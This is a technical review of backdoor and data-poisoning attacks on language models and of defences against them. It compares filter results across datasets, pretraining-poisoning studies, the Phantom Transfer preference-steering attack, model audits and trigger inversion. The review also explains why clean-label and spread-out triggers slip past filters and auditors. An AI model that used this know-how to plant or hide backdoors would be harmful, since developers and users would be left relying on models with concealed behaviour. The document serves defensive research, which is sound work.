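In 2020, Chen and Dai tested this method on 24 poisoned datasets, made by planting each of six trigger sentences in each of four text collections at poisoning rates of about 2% to 4%. The method removed at least 91% of the poison in every case, and at least 90% of what it removed was poison. However, it assumes that there is only one backdoor and that nearly all the poisoned examples share one keyword.

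### Results at high and low poisoning rates

In 2023, He and colleagues ran four of the rival filters on the same poisoned data, but did not test CUBE or keyword identification. They set each rival to discard as many examples as Z-SEQ did, except ONION, which does not discard examples and is therefore missing from the table below. Each cell again gives poison missed, then clean examples removed.

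| Dataset | Trigger | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Rare words | 66.2% / 33.4% | 7.7% / 14.4% | 0.2% / 16.1% |
| SST-2 | Fixed sentence | 64.8% / 35.1% | 2.5% / 14.6% | 0.1% / 19.0% |
| SST-2 | Rare structure | 59.7% / 39.7% | 0.7% / 6.2% | 80.9% / 45.0% |
| OLID | Rare words | 68.9% / 32.8% | 100.0% / 39.2% | 1.1% / 15.8% |
| OLID | Fixed sentence | 75.4% / 23.5% | 100.0% / 29.9% | 0.3% / 17.7% |
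| OLID | Rare structure | 81.1% / 21.0% | 25.0% / 7.0% | 0.2% / 26.7% |
| AG News | Rare words | 50.6% / 50.1% | 99.4% / 36.3% | 1.1% / 37.5% |
| AG News | Fixed sentence | 66.1% / 33.1% | 100.0% / 32.3% | 0.0% / 16.6% |
| AG News | Rare structure | 56.3% / 44.6% | 99.2% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 30.5% |
| QNLI | Rare words | 62.0% / 38.0% | 0.0% / 3.6% | 0.0% / 22.4% |
| QNLI | Fixed sentence | 77.1% / 22.9% | 31.5% / 11.4% | 0.0% / 3.5% |
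| QNLI | Rare structure | 71.6% / 27.9% | 2.6% / 10.6% | 2.4% / 10.6% |

If a filter discarded examples at random, its two rates would add up to 100%. For spectral signatures, the sum is between 98.9% and 102.1% in all twelve rows, so the method did no better than chance. Activation clustering did worse than chance on AG News and in two of the three OLID tests, where it kept almost all the poison and discarded about a third of the clean data.

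DAN's results were much closer to Z-SEQ's. Averaged over the three attacks, the attack success rate after filtering on OLID was 43.1% with Z-SEQ and 44.2% with DAN. On QNLI, it was 10.0% with Z-SEQ and 10.2% with DAN. Differences that small are within the variation between training runs. Z-SEQ was clearly better on SST-2, and DAN was clearly better on AG News. With ONION, the average success rate was still 98% or more on every dataset.

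DAN's good results depended on how much data it could discard. *SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison but allowed less data to be discarded. On SST-2, DAN missed 13.1% of the rare-word poison and removed 3.6% of clean examples. The attack success rate was 100%, compared with 9.4% in the earlier test.

DAN did worse in a more independent retest. Chen and colleagues had reported in 2022 that it missed none of the SST-2 inputs with a rare-word trigger and falsely rejected 5.3% of clean inputs. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DUP*, tried the same kind of trigger on their own BERT model, where DAN missed 40.7% and falsely rejected 5.5%. Averaged over four attacks and four models, it missed 77.5% of the poisoned SST-2 inputs and rejected 5.1% of the clean ones. Hu and colleagues' own detector missed 10.0% and rejected 6.7%. It combines distances from the three most informative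 layers with a measure of how the representation changes between layers. These tests used inputs to a finished model, not training data, and Hu and colleagues were comparing DAN with a detector they had designed.

A poisoning rate of 20% is also very high. He and colleagues lowered it for the rare sentence structure, and in these 2023 results on QNLI the filters moved far apart:

| Poisoning rate | Poison missed by clustering | Poison missed by DAN | Poison missed by Z-TOKEN | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, Z-TOKEN |
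|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | 71.8% | 0.4% | 87.1% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 100.0% | 74.8% | 0.7% | 96.1% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 24.7% | 40.2% | 0.5% | 98.0% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 19.6% |

Clustering and DAN barely reduced the attack success rate at 10% or below. Z-TOKEN did very well, but at the 1% rate it removed 20.6% of the clean examples. It was also less reliable on SST-2, where it missed 17.1% of the poison at the 1% rate, removed 18.7% of the clean examples, and cut the attack success rate from 75.6% to 38.2%. (He and colleagues give identical error rates for the two datasets at 5% and 10%, which may be a copying error. The 1% figures differ.)

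### The floor set by an unpoisoned model

Altered text sometimes fools a model that nobody has poisoned. Every classifier makes mistakes, and it may make more of them when an attacker has rewritten the input. To find this floor, He and colleagues trained a model on clean data, ran it on the same altered test inputs, and counted how often it gave the target label. These are their 2023 attack success rates:

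| Dataset | Trigger | Poisoned, no filter | Poisoned, after Z-SEQ | Unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Rare words | 100.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| SST-2 | Fixed sentence | 100.0% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| SST-2 | Rare structure | 95.9% | 29.7% | 16.9% |
| OLID | Rare words | 99.9% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| OLID | Fixed sentence | 100.0% | 37.1% | 38.5% |
| OLID | Rare structure | 99.9% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
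| AG News | Rare words | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| AG News | Fixed sentence | 99.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| AG News | Rare structure | 99.8% | 99.5% | 4.1% |
| QNLI | Rare words | 100.0% | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| QNLI | Fixed sentence | 100.0% | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| QNLI | Rare structure | 99.1% | 19.1% | 3.9% |

Z-SEQ removed practically the whole backdoor on OLID. The rare structure still worked 59.3% of the time after filtering, but the last column shows that an unpoisoned model gave the target label almost as often. He and colleagues suspect that rewriting text into the rare structure damages its meaning. This floor, the unpoisoned model's rate, also varies between experiments. For the rare structure on SST-2, it was 16.9% in 2023 and 10.1% in the 2024 paper, so a gap of a few points between a filtered model and the floor is weak evidence of a surviving backdoor.

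### Why finding most of the poison may not be enough

On AG News, Z-SEQ removed about 93% of the poison, but the rare structure still worked 99.5% of the time. The attacker had altered 21,600 news items, and the 7.2% that remained (about 1,560 items, or roughly 2% of the filtered dataset) were enough for the attack to work. DAN left about 240 altered items, and the attack success rate was 5.8%, close to the floor.

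To stop a backdoor that needs *m* poisoned examples, a filter must miss less than *m*/*N* of the *N* examples the attacker supplied. When the trigger is a fixed sentence, *m* can be tiny. Z-TREE alone missed only 0.5% of the fixed-sentence poison on SST-2, or about 70 reviews among some 41,000, and the attack still worked every time. About as many reviews with the rare structure remained after Z-SEQ, but that attack worked 29.7% of the time. A model evidently needs fewer examples to learn an exact phrase than a grammatical pattern. Raghuram and colleagues' dirty-label attack, which needed 17 reviews, also suggests this.

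This also explains why the attack on QNLI grew stronger at higher poisoning rates even though Z-TOKEN missed about the same share of the poison at every rate. The number of poisoned pairs it left behind rose from about 4 at the lowest rate to about 100 at the highest. This number doesn't fully predict the attack's strength. DAN left about 480 pairs at the highest rate but protected the model almost as well as Z-TOKEN, perhaps because the examples it misses have weaker triggers.

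The attack success rate after filtering also depends on which model is trained. Z-SEQ does not use a model, so He and colleagues could train several on the same filtered QNLI data, which still contained about 100 poisoned pairs. The attack success rate was 19.1% on BERT-Base and 15.5% on BERT-Large. On RoBERTa-Base and RoBERTa-Large, which were more accurate on clean inputs, it was 60.3% and 51.7%. A developer who tests a filter on a small model and then trains a better one on the filtered data could therefore underestimate the attack success rate.

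### A clean-label attack spread over many words

The three attacks by He and colleagues mislabelled thousands of examples, and each repeated one conspicuous feature. BITE keeps the correct labels and spreads its signal over ordinary words. In 2022, Yan, Gupta and Ren used it to poison 346 sentences, or 5% of their smaller SST-2 set, and the list of trigger words had 6,390 entries. The word "also" had the highest z-score of any trigger word, at 10.5. It had appeared in 67 positive and 27 negative sentences before the attack added it to another 124 positive ones. The bottom of the list included words the attack never added, such as "writer", which appeared in 11 positive and 10 negative sentences.

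All of these scores are well below He and colleagues' cut-off, so Z-TOKEN would probably not have flagged any of the words. DeBITE, whose cut-off is 3, would delete the strongest of them. Yan and colleagues compared it with five other defences on SST-2 in 2022, against BITE and clean-label versions of two older attacks:

| Defence | Attack success, Biblical style | Attack success, rare structure | Attack success, BITE | Clean accuracy with BITE |
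|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 49.9% | 66.2% | 91.7% |
| ONION | 35.8% | 57.0% | 60.3% | 88.4% |
| STRIP | 30.7% | 52.4% | 62.9% | 90.5% |
| RAP | 26.7% | 47.8% | 63.2% | 87.8% |
| CUBE | 31.5% | 49.9% | 66.2% | 91.7% |
| Keyword identification | 27.8% | 48.4% | 65.3% | 91.5% |
| DeBITE | 27.9% | 33.9% | 56.7% | 90.8% |

ONION, STRIP and RAP check inputs to the trained model here. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023), another study of clean-label attacks, explains that STRIP alters several copies of an input, while RAP inserts a rare word. Both methods treat it as a sign of a trigger if the model's answer hardly changes.

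DeBITE reduced BITE's success more than any other defence did and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, but the attack still worked more than half the time. CUBE changed neither the attack success rate nor the clean accuracy for any of the three attacks, so it seems to have removed nothing. Yan and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples only stand out in a model's representations when they are mislabelled. This makes sense, since a favourable review with an extra adverb still resembles other favourable reviews, unlike a hostile review labelled "positive". Keyword identification probably failed because it deletes examples that share a single keyword, and BITE does not depend on one.

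### Why BITE survives the removal of its strongest words

Yan and colleagues found that an attack made entirely of links between words and labels survived a defence that deletes the words with the strongest links. This seems odd, and they did not explain it, so the explanations here are inferences.

Words below DeBITE's cut-off can have a large combined effect. Suppose a word appears in 23 positive and 7 negative sentences. Its z-score is 2.7, so DeBITE keeps it, although it is three times as common in positive sentences as in negative ones. If a model treated words as independent evidence, three such words in one review would multiply the odds of a positive label by about 27. A lower cut-off would catch more of these words, but it would also delete more harmless words.

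This can't be the full explanation if altered test reviews like this one from the paper still fool the filtered model: "A very trashy, exploitative, and deeply emotionally charged film". Six of its words have z-scores between 4.6 and 8.0, so DeBITE would have deleted them all from the training data. The only trigger words left would have been "A", at 2.4, and "trashy", at 0.9.

The model may carry over what it learned from the remaining words to similar ones. BERT has already learned from a huge amount of text which words are used in similar ways, and BITE's strongest triggers are all adverbs. Even with "also" and "perhaps" deleted, the model could still link adverbs in general to positive reviews.

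DeBITE may also make the model worse at recognizing genuine criticism. It deletes words strongly linked to either label, which would include some of the clearest signs of a negative review. With fewer of those words in its training data, the model might answer "positive" on weaker evidence.

Finally, part of the 56.7% may not be due to the backdoor, because "deeply emotionally charged" sounds like praise and an unpoisoned model might read it that way. Yan and colleagues did not report the floor, meaning how often an unpoisoned model would give their altered reviews the target label. Human annotators found that 22% of those reviews had lost their original label, which gives a rough estimate. The floor is unlikely to reach 56.7%, because the weaker version of BITE, whose attacker sees only their own sentences, succeeded 32.3% of the time at a 1% poisoning rate, and that figure includes its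 own floor. For the rare sentence structure, the annotators found that 38% had lost their label, so DeBITE's 33.9% on that attack could be close to a complete defence.

Running an unpoisoned model on the altered reviews would show how much of BITE's remaining success is ordinary error. He and colleagues did not test BITE in either of their two papers, nor did Hu and colleagues.

### Newer filters

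Word counts also have trouble with dirty-label attacks when the changes vary from one example to the next. In their 2024 paper, He and colleagues tested an attack that replaces words with unusual synonyms, at a 20% poisoning rate. They compared their earlier word filter with a new one called SEEP:

| Dataset | Word filter: missed / clean removed | Attack success | SEEP: missed / clean removed | Attack success | Unpoisoned model |
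|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 81.5% / 13.6% | 96.6% | 9.5% / 5.7% | 29.4% | 22.4% |
| OLID | 45.7% / 1.1% | 94.4% | 6.3% / 1.3% | 76.9% | 49.6% |
| AG News | 35.7% / 20.1% | 98.9% | 0.6% / 10.6% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| QNLI | 24.3% / 18.6% | 98.5% | 0.3% / 0.5% | 15.6% | 13.4% |

A backdoored model tends to be extremely confident about poisoned examples, and SEEP uses this to find them. The developer trains a model on the suspect data and, after every pass through the data, records *p*, the probability the model assigns to each example's label. The average of 1/(1 − *p*) over these passes becomes very large as *p* approaches 1, so it separates extreme confidence from ordinary confidence. SEEP takes the 1% of examples with the highest averages as a starting set, adds the five nearest neighbours of each in the model's hidden representations, and repeats this until the new examples no longer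 resemble the starting set. On SST-2 at a 1% poisoning rate, SEEP cut the attack success rate from 83.9% to 26.3%.

All of SEEP's test attacks were dirty-label, though. Clean-label poison would be harder for SEEP to detect, because a model may be just as confident about an honest, enthusiastic review as about a poisoned one.

Newer filters for generative models often use gradients, which describe how each training example would change the model's weights. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) groups examples by their gradients and reports that CUBE mislabels many clean examples as poisoned in training data for generative models. *GradSentry* (2026) treats that method as the best existing filter and tries to improve on it. Older filters remain in use. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026)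 still relied on CUBE to find poisoned examples, but did not separately measure how many it found. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), no defence that inspected the data detected more than 6% of the poisoned examples.

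## Checking instruction data and pretraining text that have no labels

A chatbot or agent learns from two kinds of text, neither of which has labels. Pretraining text is raw writing, mostly from the web, from which the model learns to predict what comes next. Instruction data are prompts paired with written answers, which teach the model to respond usefully. A film-review classifier has two possible labels, so a developer can check whether a word appears too often with one of them. But a set of 52,000 prompts may have nearly as many different answers, so the developer has no labels to use for this check.

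A developer who suspects a particular behaviour can create labels for it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Half of the harmful requests in their data contained the trigger and were answered, and the other half did not and were refused. If there were 250 of each kind and the developer labelled every response to a harmful request as "answered" or "refused", a trigger word would have a z-score of 15.8 for "answered".

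But the developer has to separate out the harmful requests first. If the dataset also contains 100,000 harmless requests, all of them answered, "answered" covers 99.75% of the data and the trigger's z-score falls to 0.8. The developer also has to guess what the backdoor does. A developer with no guess needs a test that doesn't use labels.

### Comparing word frequencies with a reference corpus

The usual replacement compares the suspect dataset with a reference corpus, which is text that the developer trusts to be clean. If a word is far more frequent in the suspect data, somebody may have planted it. *Phantom Transfer* gives a full procedure for turning this into a filter:

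1. Choose a reference corpus that resembles the suspect data.
2. Count every word in both, ignoring capital letters.
3. Compute each word's frequency ratio, using the formula below.
4. Set a threshold using a third dataset that is also clean.
5. Remove every example that contains a word above the threshold.

The frequency *f*(*w*, *D*) of a word *w* in a dataset *D* is its count divided by the total number of words. The ratio is

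ratio(*w*) = *f*(*w*, suspect) / [*f*(*w*, reference) + *λ*/*M*]

where *M* is the size of the reference corpus and *λ* is 1. The added term deals with words absent from the reference corpus, which would otherwise have an infinite ratio. If *M* is measured in words, adding 1/*M* amounts to counting each word once more than it occurs.

The ratio for a word absent from the reference therefore depends on the sizes of the two datasets. If the word occurs *k* times among the *N* words of the suspect data, and the reference has *M* words, its ratio is *kM*/*N*. If the reference is ten times the size of the suspect data, a spelling mistake that occurs once has a ratio of 10. Unlike the z-score, the ratio does not allow for chance, so a developer should also set a minimum count.

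The threshold determines the false rejection rate. The researchers started at 1 and raised the threshold by 10% at a time until no more than 5% of the examples in a clean calibration dataset contained a word whose ratio exceeded it. The calibration data cannot be the reference corpus, because every word would then have a ratio below 1 and the threshold would stay at 1, which is far too low. Their basic version used Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 prompts and answers, as the reference corpus and Dolly, another public instruction dataset, for calibration. The resulting filter removed 3.6% of the examples in a different clean dataset, reasonably close to the intended 5%.

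If examples are 50 words long and flagged words occur independently, only about 0.1% of words can exceed the threshold if at most 5% of examples are to be flagged. For 500-word examples, the figure is about 0.01%. A threshold that suits short answers would therefore remove far too many long documents.

### When a difference of topic looks like poison

Suppose a developer is checking a million words of cookery advice against a million words of general-purpose answers. An attacker has planted a rare word 25 times and added 250 uses of "also". The developer then repeats the comparison with a million words of trusted cookery text. These are invented counts:

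| Word | Count in suspect data | Reference corpus | Count in reference | Ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "oven" | 900 | General | 29 | 30 | 28.6 |
| "oven" | 900 | Cookery | 899 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Planted rare word | 25 | Either | 0 | 25 | 5.0 |
| "also" | 3,250 | Either | 2,999 | 1.08 | 3.2 |

Nobody has tampered with "oven", but it looks more suspicious than the planted word when compared against the general reference. Using the cookery reference removes the problem. The last column uses a version of the z-score for two datasets of equal size, (*a* − *b*)/√(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the two counts. This score ranks "oven" even further ahead, because the difference in topic is real and not due to chance.

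The planted uses of "also" barely affect the ratio. The z-score of 3.2 is more noticeable, but a few contributors who often use the word could produce the same difference. Many common words differ this much between two unpoisoned datasets, so a developer who investigated every such word would have a very large number to check.

Format can cause the same kind of filtering error. When the researchers ran their basic filter on a poisoned dataset of short answers, it picked out code formatting. The examples it removed included a loop that prints "Hello World" and a one-line database query.

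These false alarms are less common when the two datasets match more closely, but the closest match may come from the same source as the suspect data. If an attacker has been adding text to that source for years, an earlier copy could also contain the poison, and a trigger equally common in both copies has a frequency ratio of about 1.

### 250 documents among 260 billion tokens

The main difficulty with pretraining text is its size. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Their datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained 72 models in all, counting three runs of every combination.

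The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Its strength was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, where a rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 produced a rise of more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

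The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. The same amount of poison is therefore a shrinking share of the data as models grow:

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned share | One trigger per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 160 million tokens |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion tokens |

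The table counts one trigger in each poisoned document. Suppose a developer checks the largest dataset against a billion-token reference corpus that doesn't contain the trigger. The formula for absent words gives the trigger a ratio of 250 × 1/260, or 0.96, so it would look slightly rarer than expected. To raise the ratio to 10, the developer would need about 10 billion tokens of trusted text, and would then have to distinguish the trigger from all the usernames, product codes and misspellings that are also missing from the reference corpus.

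A trigger made of common words would be even harder to find. A word that makes up one in 10,000 tokens occurs about 26 million times in this dataset. That count would vary by about 5,000 by chance, so 250 extra occurrences would not be noticeable.

The number of false alarms also grows with the dataset, while the number of poisoned documents stays the same. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset has about 260 million of them. A filter with a false rejection rate of 0.01% would flag about 26,000 clean documents. Even if it caught all 250 poisoned ones, only about one in a hundred flagged documents would be poisoned. The 5% rate used for instruction data would flag 13 million clean documents.

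These documents contained long stretches of gibberish, so a check for unreadable text would probably find many of them. Anthropic, which took part in the study, argued that poisoning somewhat favours defenders because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects them. It also cautioned that the number of poisoned documents needed might not stay nearly constant for larger models or for behaviour more complex than producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened their language-switching backdoor, and that their pretraining attacks did not persist through the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

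A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, reported a more harmful backdoor that did survive later training on clean data. They planted it in agents with up to 4 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Some of the poisoned documents were ordinary-looking prose, and one trigger was text that can occur naturally, so a search for unreadable passages or strange strings would have missed them.

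In the main experiments, the poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, far more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. With the most effective combination of documents and trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent carried out the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts. The backdoor still worked sometimes when poison made up only 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in those 250 documents.

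### Filters that know how the attack works

Instruction datasets are small enough for a language model to check every example. *Phantom Transfer* tested this kind of check and several other defences against an attack of the same name, which makes a model favour a chosen subject by spreading a signal across ordinary-looking text.

The researchers tested two of the defences, a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge, each in two versions. The basic version is for a developer who is looking for poison but doesn't know what kind. The oracle version gives the developer information that no real defender would have.

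The oracle version of the word-frequency filter replaces Alpaca with a clean copy of the poisoned dataset. The copy has the same prompts, and its answers come from the same model, so differences in topic and format should largely disappear.

The judge is GPT-5.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI. In the basic version, it reads up to 1,000 random examples, writes a description of anything suspicious, and then checks every example against that description. The oracle judge instead receives a full description of the attack, including the subject the attack promotes.

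Both filters stopped more conventional attacks, though not in every case. Each cell gives the share of poisoned examples that the filter found, followed by the share of clean examples that it removed:

| Poisoned dataset | Version | Word frequency | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up trigger word | Basic | 100% / 0.0% | 100% / 6.0% |
| Facts that suggest Hitler's persona | Oracle | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.07% |
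| Israeli dishes | Oracle | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Answers hidden in harmless replies (two attacks) | Oracle | Not tested | 100% / 0% |

(For the last row, the judge was GPT-5, and it knew the code that linked replies to hidden answers.)

A paraphrasing defence uses GPT-5.1-mini to rewrite every answer in the hope of destroying the signal, without deciding which examples are poisoned. This can damage good data. One prompt asked the model to classify a statement using one of four fixed phrases, and the paraphrase changed the correct answer, "Possibly false", to "Could be false", which was not an option. The defence also leaves the prompts unchanged, so a trigger word in a prompt would remain.

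To test these defences on Phantom Transfer, the researchers made datasets promoting Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini, Google's Gemma-3 and the open model OLMo-2 on these datasets, then asked each model 50 questions such as "Name your favorite religion" and recorded how often it named the promoted subject. Models trained on clean data named it well under 1% of the time.

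The last column below averages this rate over the four models and four subjects:

| Defence | Poisoned examples removed | Clean examples removed | Answers naming the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 51% |
| Random deletion | 10% | 10% | 56% |
| Basic word frequency | 4.1% to 5.1% | 3.6% | 52% |
| Oracle word frequency | 4.3% to 5.4% | Not reported | 53% |
| Basic judge | 0.1% to 1.2% | 7.8% | 53% |
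| Oracle judge | 1.4% to 5.8% | Not reported | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | Not applicable | Not applicable | 36% |

The word-frequency filters removed about as much poisoned data as a filter that deletes about 5% of any dataset would. The basic judge did worse, removing a larger share of the clean dataset than of any poisoned one. Deleting examples at random removed more poisoned data than any of the four filters did.

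The attack was no weaker after random deletion, and the five-point increase is probably variation between training runs. The differences between the filters are about as small, so they are weak evidence of which is best. Paraphrasing had a clearer but uneven effect. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the rate for Reagan fell from 76% without any defence to 24% after paraphrasing, while the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 46% to 52%.

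The oracle judge's choices show why knowing about the attack did not help much. In the dataset promoting Catholicism, it removed a few answers with some connection to the subject, such as a recommendation of the film *Silence* and an answer that called humans "soulful", but the signal remained in the rest.

Five more defences tested on GPT-4.1 Mini also failed. Four of them looked for unusual examples using numerical representations from a separate sentence-encoding model. They included activation clustering and spectral signatures, along with SPECTRE, a variant of spectral signatures that uses more robust statistics, and Isolation Forest, a general method for finding outliers. The fifth was a classifier that the researchers trained on real poisoned examples for the same four subjects. These are the shares of answers naming the subject afterwards:

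| Subject | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation Forest | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% | 34% |
| Reagan | 76% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% | 56% |
| Stalin | 65% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 46% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 36% |

The classifier sorted examples into five groups, one clean and four poisoned, and was right only 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It stopped the attack for Stalin, the subject it recognised best. A real developer would not have examples of the attack to train the classifier on.

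### How far the result carries over to other datasets

Every example in these datasets was poisoned, which makes the test unfair to some of the filters. Activation clustering, for example, relies on poisoned examples being in the minority. No filter could leave the developer with clean data either, because after removing 5% of the examples, the rest would still be poisoned.

In Phantom Transfer, the poisoned share of the dataset mattered more than the number of poisoned examples, so an attacker who contributes only a small part of a dataset would also have less effect. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Adding trusted data can therefore weaken this attack, if the developer has enough of it. Adding trusted data would do little against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted by fine-tuning. When they increased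 the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked.

The planted trait was a preference for a person, country or religion, which is very different from making an agent run harmful code. Its strength was unpredictable. When the researchers tried to make the largest Gemma-3 model favor each of 30 public figures, the rate at which it named the figure rose by more than 10 percentage points for only ten of them. The training answers were all very short, and the researchers did not test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern across many of them.

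Another experiment poisoned only half of the dataset, planting a backdoor that made models favour Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Reagan. The backdoor survived both the oracle judge and paraphrasing, so these two defences can fail even when half the data is clean.

### Auditing the trained model

The researchers also audited models trained on the poisoned data. Their simplest audit put four direct questions to the model, such as what it is loyal to, and asked GPT-5 whether anything about the answers seemed wrong. They compared the unconditional preference for Reagan with the backdoor that Reagan's name activates:

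| Model | Flagged, unconditional preference | Flagged, backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma-3 | 30% | 10% |

For the unconditional preference, direct questions did much better than any data filter, but they often didn't show what was wrong. GPT-5 identified the problem as a steered preference in 0% to 60% of evaluations, depending on the model, and mentioned Reagan in at most 40%. Some of the flags may therefore have been reactions to something else about the fine-tuned models. Gemma-3 was the only unpoisoned model in the comparison, so the false alarm rate for the others is unknown.

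Another audit supplied the first words of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and judged how the model continued. The two OpenAI models could not be tested this way because they don't let the auditor write the start of an answer. GPT-5 flagged 60% of evaluations for Gemma-3 and 100% for OLMo-2 when the preference was unconditional. It also flagged 40% for the unpoisoned model.

Petri is an automated tool in which one language model prompts another at length and a third scores the conversation. It hardly separated poisoned models from clean ones. On its ten-point scale for behaviour that needs attention, the poisoned models with an unconditional preference scored between 6.2 and 7.8 with the default instructions, and the unpoisoned model scored 6.4.

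GPT-5 did not identify the backdoor in any of the four models from their answers to direct questions, even though it often found Gemma-3's answers odd. None of the four questions mentioned Reagan, so none contained a trigger for the backdoor.

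## Searching a trained classifier for a hidden trigger

A developer who has a classifier's weights can search for a hidden trigger without knowing what it is or what the attacker wanted. This search, called trigger inversion, is for a string that, when added to many different inputs, makes the model give the same wrong output. It requires the weights and usually a few clean examples, but not the training data.

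### The search and the decision rule

If a backdoor makes a film-review classifier call negative reviews positive, some short string should turn almost any negative review positive. A clean model should have no string that works as well. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, build their detector on this assumption. The search goes as follows:

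1. Pick a label *y* and treat it as the possible target label.
2. Take a small set *D* of clean examples with other labels. Shen and colleagues used 20 per class.
3. Search for the string *t* that gives the lowest loss, defined below, when added to those examples.
4. Repeat for every label, and keep the string with the lowest loss of all.
5. Flag the model if that loss is below a threshold *β*.

The loss is the cross-entropy between the model's output and the label *y*. For one example, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to *y*. The search minimises the average over all the examples:

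*L*(*t*, *y*) = mean over *x* in *D* of [−ln *p*(*y* | *x* + *t*)]

Here *x* + *t* is an example with the string added. The loss is 0 if the model is certain of *y* every time, and 0.69 if it gives *y* a probability of one half every time. These are invented results for a backdoored model and a clean one, with five reviews for each search:

| Model | Label searched for | Probability of that label, with the best string added | Loss | Attack success rate |
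|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | Positive | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.60 | 0.12 | 100% |
| Backdoored | Negative | 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.55, 0.10 | 1.16 | 40% |
| Clean | Positive | 0.80, 0.55, 0.30, 0.65, 0.45 | 0.65 | 60% |
| Clean | Negative | 0.60, 0.35, 0.25, 0.75, 0.15 | 1.03 | 40% |

With a threshold of 0.3, the developer would flag the first model, whose lowest loss is 0.12, and pass the second, whose lowest loss is 0.65. The search also suggests that the target label is "positive".

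A string can have a high attack success rate but a loss too high for the rule to flag the model. For example, if a string makes the model give every negative review a 55% chance of being positive, its attack success rate is 100% but its loss is 0.60. The loss is low only when the model is confident in the target label, as a backdoored model usually is when the input contains its trigger.

Choosing the threshold *β* is harder than applying it. Shen and colleagues set it for each task using models already known to be clean or backdoored. A developer with one downloaded model has no such collection, and a threshold chosen using other models may not suit it. For three further attacks, they reported results at a threshold of 0.3 for two and 1 for the third, values they apparently chose after looking at the losses.

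The rule also works less well on weak backdoors. In 2022, Shen and colleagues trained some models to respond less confidently to their triggers, then mixed them with an equal number of clean ones. The detector classified 80% to 85% of the models correctly when the attack success rate was between 79% and 85%, but only 55% to 65%, not far above guessing, when the rate was between 43% and 53%. BITE's attack success rate on film reviews, 62.8%, lies between those two ranges.

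### Why words are harder to search than pixels

Researchers first used trigger inversion on image classifiers. A program can make a pixel very slightly brighter, and the gradient of the loss shows which small changes would lower the loss. By making many such changes, the program finds a pattern that works as a trigger.

A trigger made of words can't be adjusted in small steps, because a language model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table, and the table has no entry halfway between "film" and "movie". The developer could instead try every token in turn. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so testing each one on 20 reviews takes about 610,000 predictions per label. Testing every ten-token trigger is infeasible, because there are about 7 × 10⁴⁴ of them.

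The usual way round this is to search over mixtures. Each position in the string holds a weighted average of every embedding in the vocabulary:

*v*ᵢ = Σⱼ *α*ᵢⱼ *e*(*c*ⱼ)

where *e*(*c*ⱼ) is the embedding of token *c*ⱼ, and the weights *α*ᵢⱼ for each position are never negative and add up to 1. The weights can change smoothly, so the program can follow the gradient again.

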